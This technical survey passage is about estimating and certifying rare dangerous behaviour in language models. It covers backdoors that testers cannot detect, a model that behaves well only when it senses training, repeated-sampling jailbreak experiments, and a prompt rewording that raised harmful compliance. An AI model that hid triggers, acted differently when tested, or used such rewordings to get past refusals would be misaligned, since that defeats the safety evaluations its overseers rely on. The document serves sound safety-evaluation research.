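| Passive bound | Expected error of at least 2.4 percentage points | Random trials from Q, no data from P, and models that match exactly away from the trigger |
| Query count | About 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of reaching the trigger | Independent random trials from Q |
| Adaptive bound | Expected error of at least about 2 in a million | Trigger inputs chosen at random, and models that match exactly away from them |
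| Computational result | Does not use these values of t and u | Trapdoor one-way functions exist, the tester sees only outputs and cannot compute the function, and the senders hold the key |

If trapdoor one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, they can be used to build a trigger that defeats a black-box tester. A secret string of twelve random letters can also defeat the tester, without that assumption. Either trigger is common in use only if the people sending inputs know the secret. A cue that needs no secret, such as a date after release, could also be common in use and absent from tests, but a tester who thought of it could include it.

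### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A backdoor is a deliberately planted trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study what a client can check when an outside company trains a model. In their example, a bank orders a program for approving loans. The bank can measure the program's accuracy on random applications, but the company may have kept a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details in the application.

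"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient black-box tester can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The paper also proves that, for two simple training methods based on random features, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor even with full access to the weights and training data. This second result assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, are hard to solve, and it doesn't cover the methods that companies use to train large language models.

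The backdoored inputs must be vanishingly rare in the data distribution, or an accuracy test would reveal them. A clean-run certificate for that distribution can therefore be true even if the model has a backdoor.

The proofs are a more serious problem for anyone trying to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input makes it give a wrong answer. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, a small change to any input can make the resulting classifier give a wrong answer, yet no efficient test can distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

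### When a defender can spot a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game in which a defender checks inputs as they arrive instead of testing the model in advance. The attacker first picks a distribution and an original function from a known class. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must find another function in the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small share, α, of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

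If the defender has unlimited computing power, their lowest achievable probability of error is proportional to dα, where d is the VC dimension, and is capped at 50%, the error rate of guessing. Reliable detection is therefore possible only if α is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender learns a fresh copy of the function from random examples of its behaviour. The altered inputs are so rare that a small set of examples usually misses them all, so the copy tends to give the original answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote among the copies, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. For d = 1,001 and α = one in a million, the proof gives an error of at most about 1.5%.

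So a rarer trigger is easier for this defender to detect, even though random tests are less likely to find it. But a class of large neural networks has a very large VC dimension, which makes the condition on α much harder to meet. The method also takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable. They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can scramble the altered function so that reading its full description doesn't help the defender.

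These results also assume that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could easily plant an undetectable backdoor. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the paper's motivating case, a model that learns in training to cooperate only when it sees cues that it is being trained, because that trigger comes from the training process instead of a random draw.

### The average input and the worst input

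If r(x) is the probability that prompt x elicits the dangerous behaviour, the rate of that behaviour in use is the average of r(x) over prompts drawn from P. When an attacker can find the best prompt, the evaluator instead needs to know the maximum of r(x), which does not depend on P.

A single very rare prompt can determine the maximum probability of a dangerous answer across all prompts. A model might always give a dangerous answer to a prompt that makes up one in a trillion of those in use, and never give one otherwise. A certificate that its overall rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 1,000 would be true, but its rate on the worst prompt would be 100%.

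Neither link helps here, because the attacker chooses the distribution after the developer has fixed the model and can put all of its weight on that one prompt. The prompt is then a trillion times as likely as in ordinary use, and the total variation distance is almost 1. Only experiments can show how often real attackers find such prompts.

### Robust PAC learning

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, assume that each input x is drawn from a fixed distribution and that an attacker may then replace it with any member of a stated set, U(x), such as all images that differ from x by less than a certain amount. The robust risk is the probability, over the random draw of x, that at least one member of U(x) makes the rule err.

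They prove that any class with finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense. In ordinary PAC learning, a learner can always succeed on such a class by picking a rule from it. Here, they construct a class of VC dimension 1 for which no learner restricted to the class succeeds, however many examples it sees. A learner may instead need to combine several rules by majority vote, and the number of examples that the theorem guarantees to be enough can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

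An evaluator avoids these difficulties because the model is already fixed. They can define one trial as a random request and all its permitted variations, and count the trial as a failure if any variation produces the dangerous behaviour. The trials are i.i.d., so 3,000 trials without a failure again bound the robust failure rate at 1 in 1,000.

Even one such trial is hard to complete. If ten words in a request can each take twenty forms, the request has about 10 trillion variations. In practice, the evaluator has to search for a dangerous one and may miss it. If the search succeeds for only one in ten requests that have a dangerous variation, 3,000 clean trials can only bound the robust rate at 1%.

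The evaluator also has to define U(x) before testing. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for an image classifier, but someone attacking a chatbot can write an entirely new prompt. If U(x) includes every possible text, it is the same for every request, so one complete trial would cover every request, but nobody could carry it out.

### Mistake bounds

Nick Littlestone's 1988 work assumes no distribution over inputs. An adversary presents inputs one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before finding out the correct one. The goal is to limit the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence runs. In the realisable case, the lowest limit that a learner can guarantee is now called the Littlestone dimension.

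Littlestone's optimal algorithm keeps a list of the rules that fit everything seen so far. For each new input, it splits the list by the label each rule gives and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the algorithm keeps only the other group, and the dimension of the list falls by at least one. A class of 1,000 rules has a Littlestone dimension of at most 9, so the algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes.

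Learning against an adversary can be impossible even when learning from random examples is easy. For example, suppose each rule labels a number as dangerous if it is above some real-number cut-off. This class of rules has VC dimension 1, so it is easy to learn from random examples. But an adversary can keep choosing a number in the middle of the range where the cut-off may still lie, then say the learner's prediction is wrong. Some cut-off always fits the answers so far, so the adversary can force mistakes without limit.

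A fixed model has no useful mistake bound, because an attacker can repeat any input that reliably makes it misbehave. The bound could apply to a safety filter that the developer updates after every mistake. With 1,000 candidate filters, there would be at most nine mistakes in total, provided one candidate is perfect and the developer always learns the correct label, even after the filter misses a dangerous request. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing, so the ninth could come after a year without any.

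Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply mistake bounds to language models' replies. They treat a reply as a series of yes-or-no decisions about which pieces of text belong in it, and count as mistakes the decisions that depart from the safest reply the model can give. They assume the realisable case, in which safety training has taught the model such a reply. The lowest limit on mistakes that can be guaranteed is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe replies. Computer scientists have shown that, under a common assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no efficient algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor.

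Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable for both the developer and an attacker who has no access to the safe replies. They call this "safety symmetry" and see it as a possible advantage for the defence.

The symmetry gives little protection in practice, because neither an attacker nor an evaluator needs to calculate a mistake bound. An attacker can try prompts until one works, and an evaluator can sample replies and count the dangerous ones. The hardness result also concerns the worst possible sets of replies, so it does not show how hard any particular model is to predict.

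### Whether real models have such triggers

These proofs show what a model could do. Srivastava says that the bounds concern specially constructed models and do not imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. Whether models behave differently in tests and in use has to be measured on real traffic.

The way a backdoor is installed also limits how well it can be hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who add examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without, labelled accordingly. If the model learns the rule for recognising triggers from these examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the training and recover the rule equally well. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to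 learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, and the attacker trained on 10,000 trigger examples, the models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret key involving every position, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. But the models had memorised many of the training triggers, so an attacker who needed only a few working triggers could reuse them.

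The defender in these experiments starts with representative examples of the trigger, which an evaluator whose tests found no failures does not have. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can sometimes find them. Kaneko used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search for strings that set off the backdoor's response. With examples found this way, defenders could recover triggers made of up to eight strings that had to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. The search relied on knowing which response the backdoor would produce, which an evaluator looking for an unknown danger might not know.

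Srivastava's theorem about internal access is of limited help because it still requires random samples from P. It considers a probe that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the trigger is active. With such a probe, the tester can estimate the rate in use to any chosen accuracy without waiting for a trigger to appear in the test. If the probe is right 95% of the time both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 122 million samples by the theorem's formula. With the same access to P, 3,000 clean trials would certify a rate below 1 in 1,000 without any probe.

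Other methods use the model's structure more directly. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that needs no samples when inputs are uniformly random. An input that passes through unusually many questions before it is classified has reached a rarely used part of the tree, where a rare trigger has to be. They know of few defences of this kind and none for large neural networks. But they suggest that a developer who trained the model, and so has its training data and a record of the process, may have enough information to find a trigger that is hard to see in the finished model.

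## Experiments that sample the same prompt many times

A language model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next, so prompts lack the fixed labels that Valiant's learner could rely on. Several groups have measured how often responses vary in this way by sending the same prompt up to 10,000 times.

### A prompt without a fixed label

Suppose a developer wants a rule that sorts prompts by whether they get a dangerous answer. If a prompt gets one on 30% of attempts, labelling it safe is wrong 30% of the time and labelling it dangerous is wrong 70% of the time. No rule based only on the prompt can be right every time, so the developer is in the agnostic case, where learning can take on the order of 1/ε² examples instead of the 1/ε of the realisable case. The increase is smaller if nearly every prompt has an elicitation probability close to 0 or 1, because the best rule then makes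 few errors.

An evaluator can account for this randomness in testing by counting the prompt and the random draw together as one trial. A computer uses random numbers to pick each word, so fixing those numbers fixes the answer to a given prompt, and each combination of prompt and random numbers has one label. If the evaluator draws a fresh prompt and fresh random numbers every time, the trials are i.i.d. and their rate, p, is the average elicitation probability. As before, 3/ε clean trials are enough.

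Certifying the same rate takes many more answers when they come from only a few prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 gets a dangerous answer 10% of the time and the others never do, so that the overall rate p is 1 in 1,000. This model has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 different prompts with one answer each. If the 3,000 answers instead come from 30 prompts sampled 100 times each, its chance of passing is 74%, because 30 prompts usually include none of the bad ones. The answers cluster by prompt, much as prompts in a test suite cluster by template. Repeated sampling is therefore a poor way to certify a rate across all use, but it is the right way to study a particular request that many people will send.

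An evaluator can also try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word. A certificate from such tests covers only users who run the model at temperature 0.

### Ten thousand answers to each query

Angell and colleagues sent the 313 harmful queries in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak wording, to five safety-trained open models. They collected one answer per query at temperature 0, then 10,000 per query at temperature 1. A small model trained for the purpose graded every answer.

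| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one attempt | The same, after 10,000 attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60 |

Repeated sampling thus found 6 to 60 times as many queries with at least one harmful answer. It also changed the models' safety ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but not after 1,000 answers per query.

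Part of the increase could come from the grader. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the queries would show at least one "harmful" answer even if the model never gave one. The Olmo result limits this explanation, at least for that model, because wrongly flagging more than about 1 safe answer in 50,000, spread evenly over the queries, would have produced a figure higher than 17.9%. The published examples also include real failures, such as an answer about forged passports that opened with a legal warning and then started listing the steps.

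Each query that never got a harmful answer in 10,000 samples could still have an elicitation probability as high as about 1 in 3,300, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran a smaller experiment, testing GPT-4o and three smaller open models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Broadwater collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With more answers per prompt, every model failed at least once on more prompts, even though the main comparison used temperature 0, where repeated answers should be identical. Broadwater notes that server conditions can affect outputs. The three-answer test and the larger test also used different scoring scales.

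The failure rates depended heavily on the definition of failure. When only harmful answers counted, Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. When every failure to refuse counted as well, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of 11. When Broadwater also counted gibberish as a failure, GPT-OSS-20B's rate rose to 7.8% and the ratio fell to 2.5.

Broadwater found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but this is true only of common failures like these. Many of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found came from queries that would almost always pass a test of 100 answers. Broadwater also assumes the answers are independent and warns that the error margins may be too narrow if the answers aren't.

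### Reweighting answers from an altered model

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 queries takes more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from an altered model that often produces the dangerous behaviour, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

For a fixed prompt, let m(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is dangerous and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability, r, is the sum of m(y) · h(y) over all possible answers. If a(y) is the probability that the altered model gives answer y, multiplying and dividing by it changes nothing:

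r = Σ m(y) · h(y) = Σ a(y) · [m(y)/a(y)] · h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model, in which each dangerous answer counts as its weight, w(y) = m(y)/a(y), and each safe answer counts as zero. The evaluator therefore draws n answers from the altered model and calculates

r̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the altered model can produce every dangerous answer the original can. The weights are easy to calculate for someone who has both models, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, which the models already compute.

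Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a refusal and two dangerous answers, A and B. Together, A and B have a probability of 1 in 10,000.

| | Refusal | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.99% | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| Well-chosen altered model | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Badly chosen altered model | 50% | 49.99% | 0.01% |

The well-chosen altered model makes both dangerous answers 5,000 times as likely, so each has a weight of 0.0002. About 50 of 100 answers are dangerous, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. Its typical error is 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million answers to be as accurate.

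The badly chosen one gives dangerous answers just as often, but they are nearly always A, which has a weight of about 0.00002. B has a weight of 0.9, but 99% of samples of 100 don't contain it, and they give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. In the other 1%, B appears and the estimate is about 1 in 110, roughly 90 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average, but an evaluator who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get the low figure. The evaluator can't tell from the sample that this figure is wrong, because 50 dangerous answers with equal weights look like a precise measurement.

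Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates these effects. The variance of the estimate, divided by r², is

(1/n) · (1 − g + D)/g,

where g is the share of the altered model's answers that are dangerous. D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the dangerous answers, and is zero if it multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example g is 0.5 for both altered models, but D is 0 for the good one and about 4,050 for the bad one. The bad one is so uneven that its true variance is only 19% lower than that of ordinary sampling.

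Angell and colleagues alter the model by activation steering, which changes its internal activity as it generates text. They compare average activity on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove that direction. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the steered model with the original at each word, or switch to the original after a set number of words. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings.

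The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, both on the StrongREJECT queries and on tests of flattery and invented facts. For example, about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison can't check estimates for much rarer behaviour, because even a 1-in-10,000 behaviour appears only once on average in 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues also left out queries where the ordinary sample contained no examples of the behaviour.

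They also used the method to compare different wordings of the same request. xAI's Grok-3 wrote 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each of 309 queries. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" Ordinary sampling confirmed that the highest-scoring rewrites quickly produced harmful answers, but nobody could check the one-in-a-million estimate this way. The difference is still large enough to show that a low probability for one wording does not guarantee a low probability for another.

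### Newer estimators

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton began research on this problem in language models with their 2024 paper *Low probability estimation in language models*. They asked how often prompts from a precisely defined distribution make a small model produce one particular token (a word or part of a word). The models ran at temperature 0, so only the prompt was random. One method, importance sampling, searched for prompts that produce the token, and another extrapolated from the model's internal scores. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

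Later work mostly fixes the prompt and studies the randomly sampled answers. Yang and colleagues train the altered model instead of steering it. In their method, iterative unalignment, each training step pushes the weights towards the failure, and a penalty discourages the altered model from concentrating on a few ways of failing. Failures are too rare at first to learn from, so training uses a related signal. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be the probability that it issues the delete command.

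The experiments tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a given token, because its true probability can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion answers to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But on the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was typically still a factor of about 16.

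In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They start many answers, pause them at intervals and group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activity. Suppose 98 of 100 beginnings look like refusals and 2 look like they could become dangerous. The method can replace them with 50 of each kind. Each refusal then has a weight of 0.98/50, and each of the others 0.02/50. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out to be dangerous. It is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, although bad groups make it noisier. The same answers can be reused if the definition of danger changes.

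Multilevel splitting breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might take nine stages, with a tenth of the samples surviving each stage. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to Wu and Hilton's problem, using the model's internal activity instead of text. They studied models of one, two and four layers and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. At those probabilities, searches for rare prompts often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

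Their method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The second way of scoring is more relevant to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

The usefulness of two further methods depends on the task. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend Qwen 3 4B with a copy that has its refusals disabled. They measure how often different blends comply with harmful requests, fit a trend to the blends that comply less than half the time, and extend it to the original model. The 30-fold saving applies to sorting prompts by whether they get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts, which is easier than measuring each prompt's rate. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues,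 in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), map unusual readability values in text from a model trained on children's stories by repeatedly making small changes to its outputs. Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 and found none.

### Whether an estimate can replace a certificate

All of these methods can return a number that is far too low.

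| Method | How it reaches rare failures | When the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | Weakens refusals, then reweights | Steering doesn't make some kind of failure more likely |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Trains the model towards the failure, then reweights | Training settles on the failures it finds first |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Copies promising unfinished answers | No sampled beginning leads to the failure |
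| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Multiplies a chain of larger probabilities | The assumed distribution of internal activity has too thin a tail |
| Path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Extends a trend from less safe blends | The trend flattens out near the original model |

Yang and colleagues say that the observed weights in their diagnostic "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". An unbiased estimator doesn't solve this, because it can be correct on average and still return zero nearly every time.

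A certificate needs an upper limit that holds for every model, including one with a kind of failure nobody thought of. The minimum of about 3/ε trials applies to testers who see only random answers. An evaluator who can also read the model's probabilities could, in principle, certify the same threshold with fewer trials. Suppose the evaluator knows that every dangerous answer is at least c times as likely from the altered model as from the original. Then n clean answers from the altered model limit r to 3/(cn), and certifying a threshold ε takes 3/(cε) answers. With c = 5,000 and a threshold of one in a million, 600 clean answers would be enough, instead of three million.

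The value of c is hard to know. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so an altered model that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely. If a dangerous answer is among those, c is below 1 and the certificate takes more trials than it would with ordinary sampling. The evaluator can calculate an answer's weight only if they have the answer, so they would need some other reason to believe that the alteration makes no dangerous answer less likely.

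The evaluator can remove this risk by tossing a coin before each answer and using the original model on heads. Every answer is then at least half as likely as under the original, so c is 1/2 and 6/ε clean answers are a valid certificate. That is twice the usual number, so the method no longer reduces the number of answers needed. Blending the models at every word, as Angell and colleagues do, gives much weaker protection. If the original contributes a tenth of the blend, each word keeps at least a tenth of its original probability, but a 100-word answer may keep only 1 part in 10^100.

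So these methods reduce the 1/ε sample requirement for estimating how often known kinds of failure occur, but not for certifying that failures are rare. They are better suited to refuting a certificate, because r is at least the original model's probability of giving any dangerous answer the evaluator finds.

### Bounds for a single prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* turns that observation into an algorithm. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The algorithm uses a direction in the model's internal activity to predict which branches are likely to turn harmful, explores those, and adds up the probabilities of all the harmful answers it finds. The total grows as the search finds more harmful answers but never exceeds r, even if the predictions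 are poor. It is therefore a lower bound on r with no failure probability δ, provided the grader is right.

The paper's upper bound is an ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit. For a request for bomb ingredients, given to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 1, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million and the upper bound was 5.2%. The lower bound is the informative one, since ordinary sampling gave a lower bound of zero, but the upper bound is more than 100,000 times larger. The upper bound is loose largely because the paper gave every method a budget of only 1,000 tokens. About 70 clean answers give an upper bound of 5.2%, and just 12 give the 26% bound for Phi-4 in another experiment. Lowering the upper bound to 4 in 10 million would take about 7 million clean answers.

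To prove that a prompt is safe, an algorithm also has to account for the branches it didn't explore. The algorithm in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always expands the most probable unfinished answer and keeps running totals of the probability of acceptable answers, rule-breaking answers and unresolved answers. The chance of a rule-breaking answer lies between the second total and the sum of the second and third. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can resolve all answers above a given probability in fewer steps. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) also treats the branches it discards as unknown rather than harmless.

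This method gives a real upper limit without needing 3/ε random answers, but the limits so far have not been strict. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if at least 90% of the probability goes to acceptable answers, whereas certifying a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would require at least 99.9%. In their toxicity test on Qwen3-4B, an average of 68% of the probability went to acceptable answers and 9% to toxic ones, which left 22% unresolved. Their answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of branches grows quickly with the length of the answer.

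Like the lower bound in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, the method is more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a set of hostile instructions designed to extract private email addresses. For each of five models, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts had more than a 10% chance of leaking an address. The bound for each prompt is exact, so the 5% chance of error comes only from the choice of prompts.

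### When the grader makes mistakes

Grader error violates the realisability assumption even when the prompt and the random draw are fixed. The rule "this model never misbehaves" may be true, but it won't fit the recorded labels if the grader wrongly flags a safe answer. If the grader misses a dangerous answer, the labels support a false rule.

Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of dangerous answers it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of safe answers it flags. The probability that a random trial gets a flag is

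s · p + f · (1 − p).

If the grader has no false positives, it flags a trial with probability s · p, where p is the rate of dangerous answers and s is the share of them it catches. A run of n trials without flags therefore limits s · p to 3/n and p to 3/(sn), so the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1/s. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the test takes about 3,000 trials with a perfect grader, 3,700 with one that catches 80% of dangerous answers, and 30,000 with one that catches 10%.

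The evaluator also has to measure s by running the grader on examples of dangerous answers. Suppose the grader catches 40 out of 50. If half of the 5% error chance is allotted to this measurement, the grader's true sensitivity could be as low as 66%. With the other half allotted to the test itself, certification requires about 5,600 clean trials. If the grader catches all 50, about 4,000 are enough. Both figures assume that the 50 examples resemble the failures the model would produce. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system might produce harmful behaviour that its judge doesn't recognise, and for such behaviour s could be close to zero.

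False positives make misbehaviour at the threshold rate hard to detect when the grader's false-positive rate, f, is larger than the threshold. Suppose a grader has f = 1% and sensitivity s = 80%, and the threshold is 1 in 1,000. In 3,000 trials, a model that never misbehaves gets about 30 flags, and a model at the threshold gets about 32. Chance alone moves these counts by about 5 flags either way, much more than the difference between them. A test that wrongly certifies the model at the threshold 5% of the time, and certifies the model that never misbehaves 95% of the time, needs about 180,000 trials. It also requires knowing f to well within a tenth of a percentage point.

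Reading the flagged answers usually takes less work. A person can check 30 answers in an afternoon and clear the false alarms, after which the clean-run formula applies again. But the reviewer may clear some dangerous answers by mistake. If the grader catches 80% of dangerous answers and the reviewer recognises 95% of those, the combined sensitivity is 76%. At a threshold of one in a million, the same grader would flag about 30,000 safe answers in three million trials, so the test would need a team of reviewers or a much better grader.

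Two recent methods certify the grader. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) generates many candidate instructions for an AI judge, then tests them on separate labelled sets of malicious and benign examples. For each candidate, a Clopper-Pearson limit computed from the malicious examples bounds the judge's error rate on such cases. The method picks the best candidate after seeing the results, so it divides the allowed chance that a bound fails among all the candidates. An evaluator can use such a bound on the judge's misses to get a guaranteed minimum for s.

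*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* bounds the judge's overall error rate instead. If the judge is wrong on at most a fraction e of answers, it misses dangerous answers in at most a fraction e of trials, so n trials without a flag limit p to 3/n + e. If e is at or above the threshold, no number of trials can show that p is below it. The bound also requires the model under test and its settings to stay the same.

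That condition rules out using such a bound directly in importance sampling, where the judge grades answers from an altered model. False positives also distort the estimate more there. In the three-answer example, a refusal has a weight of about 2, so if the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 100 answers from the well-chosen altered model, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50.

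## Experiments that predict the success of repeated attacks

Attackers can usually make many more attempts than a tester can. Several groups have therefore tried to predict the results of thousands of attempts from about a hundred, by making assumptions about how success rates vary between prompts.

### How a small rate grows with repetition

If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

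1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a more than 99.9% chance after 1,000. If p is 1 in 100,000, the attacker needs about 69,000 attempts for an even chance.

The formula works for a single prompt, but it can be badly wrong for a set of prompts if the tester uses their average success rate. The table shows three sets of prompts that each have an average success rate of about 1% per attempt.

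| Success rates in the set | Prompts that have worked after 1 attempt each | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 prompt in 10 works 10% of the time, the rest 1 time in 10,000 | 1% | 11% | 19% | 67% |
| 1 prompt in 100 always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per prompt can't distinguish these sets. Using the average rate gives the figures for the uniform set, which are the highest possible because, when rates vary, many of the successes come from prompts that have already worked.

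Measuring each prompt separately can lead to the opposite mistake, underestimating the risk. In the mixed set, a tester who tries every prompt 100 times will see no success on about 89% of them. If the tester assumes those prompts never work, they will predict that only 11% of prompts will work at least once in 10,000 attempts, when the true figure is 67%.

In real sets of prompts, the success rate varies from prompt to prompt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how this variation affects the results of repeated attempts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over prompts shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of prompts that have never worked by about the same factor. This happens when the set contains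 many prompts with very small success rates, which remain after the easy prompts have worked.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method called SABER on this pattern. They assume that the success rates of different queries follow a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), and that attempts on the same query are independent. Averaging (1 − p)^k over that distribution gives the share of queries that have never worked after k attempts. For large k, it is approximately

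C · k^(−a),

where C depends on a and b. If a is small, many queries have tiny success rates and the share falls slowly. With a = 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by 2.5. If 40% of queries have never worked after 100 attempts, about 16% will never have worked after 1,000, and 6% after 10,000.

To estimate a, the tester counts the successes on each query and finds the values of a and b that make those counts most probable. This method treats a query with no successes in 100 attempts as evidence of a low rate rather than a rate of zero. The most accurate version of SABER starts from the share observed after 100 attempts and uses the power law only to extrapolate from it.

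Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful queries, using three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two graders. For each of the 12 combinations, they used 100 attempts per query to predict the share of queries on which the attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. SABER's predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average and 6 at most, compared with an average of 12.0 for a forecast that treated each query's observed success rate as exact. Changing the grader could shift the measured success rate by more than SABER's largest error. For one attack on Llama, the rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one grader and 88.0% with the other.

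The number of attempts also affected which attack looked more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. A developer who ranks attacks by their success rate on a single attempt could therefore prepare for the wrong one.

The fitted values of a and b describe the chosen set of queries, so the forecast may fail if attackers ask for something else. A beta distribution also gives no query a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. This would be too high for a system that blocks some requests every time, or that suspends an account after ten refusals.

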